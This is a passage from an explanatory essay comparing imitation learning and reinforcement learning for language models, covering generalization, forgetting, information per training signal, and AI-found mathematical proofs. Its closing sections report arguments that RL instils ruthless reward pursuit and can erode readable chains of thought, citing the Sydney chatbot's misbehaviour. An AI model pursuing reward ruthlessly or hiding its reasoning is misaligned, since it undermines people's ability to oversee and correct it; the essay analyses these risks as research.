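Lambert interprets the drop as evidence that SFT destroyed spatial reasoning the model already had. A simpler possibility is that the model kept answering with "north" and "east", the only directions in its training examples, when the task required "left" and "right". Nearly every answer would then be wrong even if the model's spatial reasoning were intact. Demonstrations that mixed both kinds of direction would test imitation more fairly, because the model would have to read the instructions to know which kind to use.

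The RL models had also been through SFT first. Chu and colleagues found that RL could not achieve its gains without this stage, which stabilized the output format. Their result favours RL after some SFT over continued SFT on one fixed rule, a narrower claim than the paper's title.

### Imitation supplies the strategies

RL doesn't always generalize either. *Select and Improve*, the 2026 study of arithmetic in a finite number system, directly tests what RL can do with different demonstrations.

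Its problems can be illustrated with ordinary numbers. An *evaluation* problem gives the starting number and the steps, such as "Take 7, add 3, and double it." An *inversion* problem gives the steps and the result and asks for the starting number, such as "What number, plus 3, then doubled, is 20?" *Forward* reasoning applies the steps in order, which suits evaluation but turns inversion into an equation to solve. *Backward* reasoning undoes the steps from the end, which suits inversion but is awkward for evaluation.

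Three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from forward solutions, backward solutions or an even mixture, always on problems with two to five steps. GRPO then trained them on problems that were either equally long or longer. The table gives their accuracy on problems with six to nine steps:

| Demonstrations | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
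| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

After SFT, the mixed model picked a strategy more or less at random. Within about 40 updates, RL taught it to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. The forward-only model, which had only one strategy, never produced backward reasoning and solved about 11% of the longer inversion problems both before and after RL.

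RL on short problems made both single-strategy models worse on longer ones. RL improved how well models carried out a strategy only when the RL problems were harder than the demonstrations. After RL on these harder problems, the backward-only model's score on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%.

*Select and Improve* attributes most of the mixed model's gain to choosing the right strategy, but that share depends on which improvement is counted first. If the mixed model had chosen perfectly but carried out each strategy only as well as the single-strategy models did after SFT, it would have scored about 70%, achieving roughly half of the total gain. If its execution had improved first while its choices stayed random, it would have scored only about 55%, leaving most of the gain to selection. There is no single correct split because the effects of selection and execution depend on each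 other.

The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and its RL runs lasted at most 1,000 updates. Within those limits, RL determined how well the model used the strategies that imitation had made available.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's other abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT at similar performance on the new task. They attribute the difference to how far training moves the model, measured by KL divergence. Many policies can solve a task, and RL tends towards those closest to the starting model.

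The three-answer example shows why. Suppose a checker accepts any solution that reaches 5,050, so A and C are both correct, and training stops when 99% of answers pass. A policy gradient ends with about 98.6% A and 0.4% C, because it mostly strengthens the correct answer the model already gives. SFT on a textbook that always uses pairing might end with 98% C and 1% A. Both models are equally accurate, but the KL divergence, averaged over the original model's answers, is about 0.13 for RL and 4.2 for SFT.

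A formula in the survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, makes the difference explicit. It rewrites the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled its own answers:

$$\nabla_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The fraction acts as a reward. It is zero for every answer except the demonstration y*, and its value for y* rises as the model's probability of writing y* falls. A demonstration of C, at 1%, gets a reward of 100. SFT therefore pushes the model most strongly towards the demonstrations it was least likely to write. A method called DFT reduces this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. For a one-token answer, this cancels the fraction's denominator, but the model then learns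 as slowly from an unlikely demonstration as RL does from an unlikely success.

Imitation does not inherently cause forgetting. If every demonstrator in the example used A, SFT would stay close to the starting model too. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT on answers written during an RL run also causes less forgetting. Lambert writes that Shenfeld and colleagues traced the whole difference to training on the model's own samples, and that lowering the probability of wrong answers had no discernible effect.

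SFT can cause forgetting because it has to cover everything in its new data, and making room for that data can take probability away from old behaviour. RL concentrates on a few high-scoring answers, which might suggest that it would forget more than SFT, but as Lambert points out, this assumes a policy with a single peak. A language model's policy has many peaks, and RL can shift probability towards one without disturbing the others.

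It is less certain how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Lambert gives an R² of 0.96 for the experiments in *RL's Razor*, meaning that a fitted curve explained nearly all the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or an R² of only 0.27. *Retaining by Doing* describes the evidence in *RL's Razor* as coming mostly from synthetic tasks. Its own estimates of KL divergence used 100 examples each, so noise may have weakened the correlation. Both studies still found that RL caused less forgetting.

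RL can still make a model lose abilities it had. PPO made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward and never fully restored performance on two of the reading tests, perhaps because staying close to the old model on customers' prompts doesn't guarantee staying close on other text. Ouyang and colleagues had more success when they added imitation to the RL updates, in the form of next-token prediction on pretraining text, which repaired much of the damage.

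Many developers have since dropped the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it. If such models stay near their starting point, the cause must be another part of the training, such as learning from their own samples.

### When copying a stronger model wins

DeepSeek used imitation successfully in its work on the reasoning model R1. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning that R1 had written, and this model beat one of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly by RL.

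The two models were the same size, but the imitator received finished solutions from a much larger model, while the RL model had to find its own by trial and error. Once one model has learned through RL to use C, a second model can copy C directly, even if it would almost never have produced C on its own.

The result shows that RL is best done once, in a model strong enough to succeed, and that training smaller models to imitate that model takes less compute than repeating RL in each of them. It doesn't show that imitation can replace RL, because R1 had acquired its way of reasoning through RL. People could in principle write such long reasoning by hand, but they would have to produce a great deal of it, including the false starts. The compute counted for imitation should therefore include the compute used to train R1.

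The ranking can also reverse when models get many attempts per problem, as it did in Wu and colleagues' comparison of RL and SFT.

### On-policy distillation

Like DAgger, *on-policy distillation* corrects the learner on its own attempts. The student writes the answer, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each token. As Lambert explains, this minimizes the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, averaged over the student's own answers:

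$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here π_T is the teacher and π_θ is the student. In the simplest version, each token's score is log(π_T/π_θ), which is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does.

Suppose again that the student first chooses between plain addition and a shortcut, and then between the faulty shortcut and pairing. The teacher starts with a shortcut 90% of the time and continues with pairing 90% of the time. The student happens to write B:

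| Token in the student's answer | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score from the teacher | Policy gradient signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a shortcut | 10% | 90% | +2.2 | −0.46 |
| Continue with the faulty one | 90% | 10% | −2.2 | −0.46 |

The last column is B's reward of 0 minus the average reward of 0.46. RL with a single final reward discourages both tokens, while the teacher's scores encourage the shortcut and discourage only the mistake. The student gets this information from a failed attempt, so the method is useful when RL has no successful attempts to reinforce, as in Verma's bug-fixing experiment.

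Like RL, on-policy distillation gives numerical scores to the student's own fresh attempts, but the scores measure agreement with the teacher instead of success. The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the teacher's ability limits the student as it does in imitation. If the teacher always used plain addition, the student would be trained to stop using pairing. The developer also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which a company that sells only finished text may not provide.

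### Which conditions favour which method

Jiang and colleagues recommend SFT when a model is unfamiliar with a task or rarely succeeds at it. They report that SFT followed by RL typically gives the best published results where a reliable reward model is available. The combination should do well because it uses both demonstrations and rewards, so its results don't show that either stage is better for the same money.

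The starting success rate is the easiest condition to check before training, by sampling the model. Some hybrid methods in the survey deal with a low rate by giving the model the beginning of a demonstrated solution and using RL for the rest. Another method switches to SFT whenever the model's own attempts score below a threshold.

| Condition | Favours imitation | Favours on-policy distillation | Favours RL |
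|---|---|---|---|
| Available demonstrations | Many good ones, preferably with several strategies | A stronger model whose token probabilities are accessible | Few, or none as good as the desired result |
| Checkable reward | None that developers can trust | Not needed | A program, or a judge that is hard to fool |
| Starting success rate | Near zero | Low, if the teacher can still guide the student's attempts | High enough for regular successes, but well below 100% |
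| Tolerance for lost diversity | Low, as in brainstorming or when many attempts are possible | Moderate, because the student may settle on a few of the teacher's answers | High, as when users see one answer and want it to be right |
| Need to preserve other abilities | Only if the examples resemble the model's own writing | Probably good, since the student trains on its own samples | Good, though developers should still test for losses |

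## Estimating how much of a model's ability comes from each

Commercial models are trained with both imitation and RL, and outsiders can't rerun either stage to see what it contributed. In July 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that imitation still accounts for most of what these models can do, and suggested that its contribution is vastly larger than RL's. He counts pretraining and SFT as imitation, and by RL he mainly means RLVR.

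Companies use RLVR because it works, and Byrnes expects them to use it more. His claim is about where an ability first came from, regardless of the loss function. If one company trains a model with RLVR and another fine-tunes its own model on the first model's published reasoning, Byrnes credits the second model's gain to RL, even though the second company used only imitation. By this rule, the smaller model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning got its reasoning ability from RL.

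Some of his evidence comes from the studies in which base models catch up when given many attempts. He warns against relying on these studies too heavily because they tested open models that are now old.

### One bit per attempt

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, learning that an event with probability p has happened conveys −log₂ p bits. Toby Ord uses this measure to compare the two kinds of training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

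Pretraining gives the model the correct next token after every prediction, whereas RL with a pass-or-fail checker gives it at most one bit of information after it has written thousands of tokens.

| Training signal | Information per token, at most |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | about 16 bits |
| Pretraining, once the model predicts text well | about 3 bits |
| RL on reasoning of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
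| RL on tasks that take a million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

One bit per attempt is also the best case. Dwarkesh Patel points out that a verdict conveys little when the model almost always fails. With a success rate of p, the average information per attempt is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Each of the model's own attempts conveys, on average, 1 bit at a success rate of 50% but only 0.08 bits at 1%. If a checker accepts only C in the three-answer example, one demonstration of C conveys 6.6 bits, as much as about 80 of the model's own attempts. Patel also uses the formula to explain why self-play, which keeps the success rate near 50%, has been so productive.

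Learning the correct next token gives a model at least as much information as learning only whether its own guess was right, because the correct token also reveals whether the guess was right. For example, if a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, learning the correct token conveys 1.49 bits on average, while learning only whether its guess was right conveys 0.91. Several readers objected to Patel's graph, which showed RL conveying more information than supervised learning at success rates above 50%.

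Byrnes concludes that if RLVR took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He had vaguely recalled hearing of a share above 50%, then switched to 20% after a reader reported that figure from an AI model, whose answer was partly a guess about private systems. Neither number is a measurement, but the choice between them hardly affects this argument because the gap in information per token is so large.

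He adds that RLVR would also account for about 0.01% of the changes to the weights, unless the learning rates differ drastically. This step is much weaker, because one bit of reward can determine the direction of a large change. When an attempt succeeds, the update raises the probability of every token in it, so the weights might move about as far per token as in pretraining. A commenter under Byrnes's post tentatively suggested this as a starting point.

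Ord gives several reasons for caution. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, partial credit could raise the limit for RL, and some information is far more useful than the rest. For example, the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use. Because RL provides little information, he expects models to improve greatly on the tasks developers train them on and less on others.

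The coin-toss experiments are a more basic problem for this way of counting. Random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, even though they contain no information about which answers are right.

### From one in a thousand to nine in ten

Byrnes also compares the two stages by how much each raises the success rate. In his made-up example, imitation takes a model from a random start to succeeding once in a thousand attempts, and RL takes it from there to 90%. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the improvement:

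$$\log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 10 \qquad\qquad \log_2 \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322$$

The second calculation assumes that a model with random weights would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Imitation then supplies 97% of the bits. Byrnes adds that the last ten bits matter a great deal in practice, because hardly anyone would use a model that fails 999 times out of a thousand.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. Most of the 322 bits account for things like spelling and grammar, without which no answer could be right. If we start instead from a model that writes fluent English and solves the problem once in a million attempts, getting to one in a thousand takes 10 bits, so imitation and RL contribute equally. Byrnes could fairly reply that fluency is an ability too, and that it came from imitation. But someone who wants to know where a model's skill at mathematics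 came from would probably start from the fluent model.

Longer tasks change the totals more than the proportions. In the earlier 20-step task, RL raised the success rate per step from 10% to 95%, which adds up to 65 bits over the whole task. That is far more than ten bits, but imitation's contribution grows as well, because a random model would be far less likely to complete 20 steps than one.

### Few bits, but about the right thing

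In an essay, the machine learning researcher Beren Millidge asks why RL works so quickly when it gets so little information. By his account, models often improve markedly within ten updates, and a few hundred or thousand can take them from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly. He argues that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of what pretraining teaches about the next token is irrelevant to that task. Pretraining therefore has a low *signal-to-noise ratio* for any one task.

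This also explains why RL depends on a strong base model. A few bits of relevant information are enough to adjust a model that can almost do the task, but not to teach it a language from scratch. Millidge sees mid-training as a way to reduce how much RL has to change the model. The explanation is compatible with Byrnes's claim, and Byrnes recommended the essay.

Millidge is less convincing when he uses the same idea to explain why SFT on a model's own successes does worse than RL. He thinks incidental tokens obscure the useful signal in the SFT loss. Training on old samples is at least as good an explanation, since the gap nearly disappeared in some of the experiments that drew new samples in every round.

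A commenter under Byrnes's post questioned whether the amount of information matters much. A model has to store many facts, such as which pastry a bakery is famous for, but its goals and general habits of reasoning may need very little space. The commenter noted that a working PPO training script fits into 500 lines of Python. RL could therefore contribute a tiny share of the information and still determine much of how the model behaves. Byrnes largely agreed but pointed out that pretraining also shapes goals. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has picked up something like goal-directed behaviour from human writing.

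### What developers pay for

Byrnes also points out that AI companies still spend large sums on text for models to imitate, especially reasoning written by experts. He quotes an estimate of $10 to $15 billion a year per company for "data", but this seems to include spending on RL environments, which he couldn't separate out. The spending shows that imitation is still worth paying for, but it doesn't show that imitation contributes most to a model's ability.

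Other readers drew the opposite conclusion from spending on compute. They argued that a sensible company would move compute between methods until an extra dollar achieved as much in one as in the other. If RL gets 20% of the compute, an extra dollar spent on it must be as valuable as one spent on pretraining, which seems odd for such an inefficient method. Byrnes replied that RL makes a small change that companies badly want. Imitating a model that already reasons well would be cheaper, and companies do that when they can, but someone has to train the first such model.

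Another commenter added that pretraining has reached steeply diminishing returns, with ten times the compute removing only about 11% of the loss that training can still reduce. Two methods can be equally valuable at the margin even if one has contributed far more in total, so the compute argument doesn't refute Byrnes. But if the guessed 20% is roughly right, the argument does show that RL is worth much more to developers than 0.01% would suggest.

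### Reasoning that people can still read

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. People can mostly follow these steps, which Byrnes takes as a sign that RL has changed the models relatively little. Imitating human text produces readable reasoning by default. A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the steps, so with enough RL the steps should become stranger and harder to follow.

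He acknowledges that Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argues in the other direction, starting from the claim that most of a model's ability comes from imitation and inferring that its reasoning is readable. Each inference may be sound, but using each to support the other would be circular.

Readability is a weak measure of RL's influence. The token-borrowing experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues showed that RL can greatly improve a model's choices while its English stays readable. A commenter similarly objected that a model can keep writing ordinary sentences while the computation behind them changes. Byrnes accepts that RL may have added some new ways of thinking, but denies that it could have transformed the models completely without making their reasoning hard to read. He compares such a transformation to that of a mathematician whose notes, after decades of study, would baffle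 her teenage self.

### A counterexample in geometry

Much of this dispute concerns models from 2025 or earlier. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős. This is a stronger test of whether language models can go beyond their human sources.

The problem is to place n points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős found a fine grid with about n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs, for some constant c, and conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better. The exponent approaches 1 as n increases. The model proved that for infinitely many n there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

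Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shortened proof and explain why people had missed it. Each point in Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural generalization is to choose a richer number system and take more and more points from it. Sawin, one of the nine authors, says this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid in any such system, so nothing suggests that changing the system helps. The model instead kept the range of sizes fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Number theorists already knew how to construct suitable sequences.

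The proof itself is well supported. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This version assumes only two earlier theorems without proof.

Opinions differ on how original it is. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the tools as existing ones in an apparently new application, and quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, credits it with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, criticizes the model's paper for not citing closely related work. She believes the same group of experts would have found the counterexample in similar time if they had looked for one, but most people believed Erdős and had no reason to look.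 Jacob Tsimerman looked briefly without finding one, and he warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished.

In the terms used earlier, the proof looks like a new combination of known steps. Timothy Gowers, another of the authors, suggests a way to measure how hard such a combination is to find. He asks for the shortest string of hints, k bits long, that would let an expert reconstruct the proof in time t, and takes the difficulty to be roughly

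$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ strings. A first hint might be to look for a counterexample. Another might be to try number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guesses, while calling this wild speculation, that the whole string would be fairly short.

His measure can be related to Byrnes's because a ten-bit hint, which picks one of 1,024 possibilities, is about enough to turn one success in a thousand attempts into nearly constant success. If pretraining had already given the model an expert's knowledge, RL would have needed to add only a few bits to make this proof likely. The result is therefore consistent with Byrnes's account, but it is equally consistent with RL having contributed much more.

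OpenAI has not disclosed enough to decide between these possibilities. It describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics, but doesn't say how much of the training was RL. Outside experts saw only an edited chain of thought, in which the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples and tried many ideas quickly before settling on the right one. RL might have taught it this persistence, but to find out, someone would have to give the same problem to the model as it was before RL.

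A second model came close to the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access, in a system that carried partial results and failed attempts through 15 rounds of exploration. It produced a draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof, which suggests the idea was not unique to one company's training. However, the researchers already knew the conjecture was false, and the system around the model contributed to the search.

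### A proof that mathematicians struggle to read

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens.

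Search on this scale, with a proof checker to identify successes, can find results that the model is unlikely to produce in a single attempt, even after imitation learning and RL. Such a result is weak evidence of what the model would do on its first try.

The source of the main idea is also uncertain. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI took the same broad approach as the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related problems. Buckmaster said that almost nobody else was pursuing that approach. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of the mathematicians' work.

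According to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), mathematicians working on closely related results had used OpenAI's coding tool for months, including with unpublished drafts. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not accessed the mathematicians' private data, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their use of the tool had helped improve its models. There is no proof that it did, but OpenAI's result is poor evidence that RL discovers new methods, because its central approach may have come from people.

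NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from it so far. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the 166-page manuscript was not written for humans, though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

Byrnes made his case before the Navier–Stokes announcement, mainly with the unit-distance proof in mind. He contrasts such results with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which within days surpassed what people had learned about those games over centuries. He argues that if RLVR did something similar for mathematics, experts would need years to learn the new concepts, but they could understand the unit-distance proof quickly with concepts they already had. To him this looks like human knowledge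 absorbed by imitation, with a small addition at the end.

One commenter objected that Go is a misleading standard because most fields lack the properties that made rapid progress in Go possible. Byrnes replied that this strengthens his claim, since it helps explain why RL on language models has not built up a comparable body of knowledge. The commenter was mostly concerned with a separate question, how fast AI might progress.

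Another commenter argued that mathematical discoveries usually rearrange familiar concepts around one small new idea. On this view, the unit-distance proof is typical of human discovery, and its familiar ingredients don't show that RL contributed little. Byrnes answered that such a discovery is only a small increment, and that mathematicians needed many such increments, over about 200 years, to get from the beginnings of number theory to its most advanced modern parts. Byrnes's standard is demanding, since few individual mathematicians would meet it either.

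The Navier–Stokes proof fits Byrnes's description less well, because experts have not absorbed it quickly. But it may be difficult because it is poorly written, not because it contains new concepts. If a clearer version still required mathematicians to learn unfamiliar ideas, and those ideas came from the model, that would be evidence against his description.

### From training method to behaviour

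Byrnes cares about the proportions partly because he expects the two methods to produce different behaviour. Imitation makes a model behave roughly like the people who wrote its training data, including their faults. RL reinforces whatever raises the reward, so abilities built by RL should come with a ruthless, single-minded pursuit of reward.

He exempts RLHF from this argument because he doesn't think it creates much ability. He thinks it makes models nicer and, if anything, slightly less capable. InstructGPT's drops in performance on several public tests fit this view, as does Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF raised approval while barely improving correctness. But whether the view holds depends on what counts as an ability. Labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT to its SFT baseline, and many users would count better instruction-following as an ability.

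Byrnes gives Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as an example of misbehaviour from imitation. He says, based on a comment by the writer Gwern, that it had no RL. Sydney behaved badly, but in a recognizably human way. Byrnes contrasts this with more recent models that pursue goals ruthlessly, and expects more RLVR to make models' behaviour even less human-like.

A commenter replied that percentages are little comfort because nobody knows how fast this dilution happens. A model could get nearly all its knowledge from imitation and still end up ruthless, with a few human habits left over. The commenter also found the human starting point less reassuring because the training data include the writings of sociopaths and stories about minds invented to be alien, which RL could recombine and exaggerate. Byrnes called this view reasonable overall. He couldn't calculate the rate of dilution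 from first principles, but he thought the behaviour of existing models provided some evidence.

That evidence worries him. If RLVR accounts for only a small part of what models can do, and models already show the kind of misbehaviour he expects from RL, then a small amount of RL is enough to cause it.
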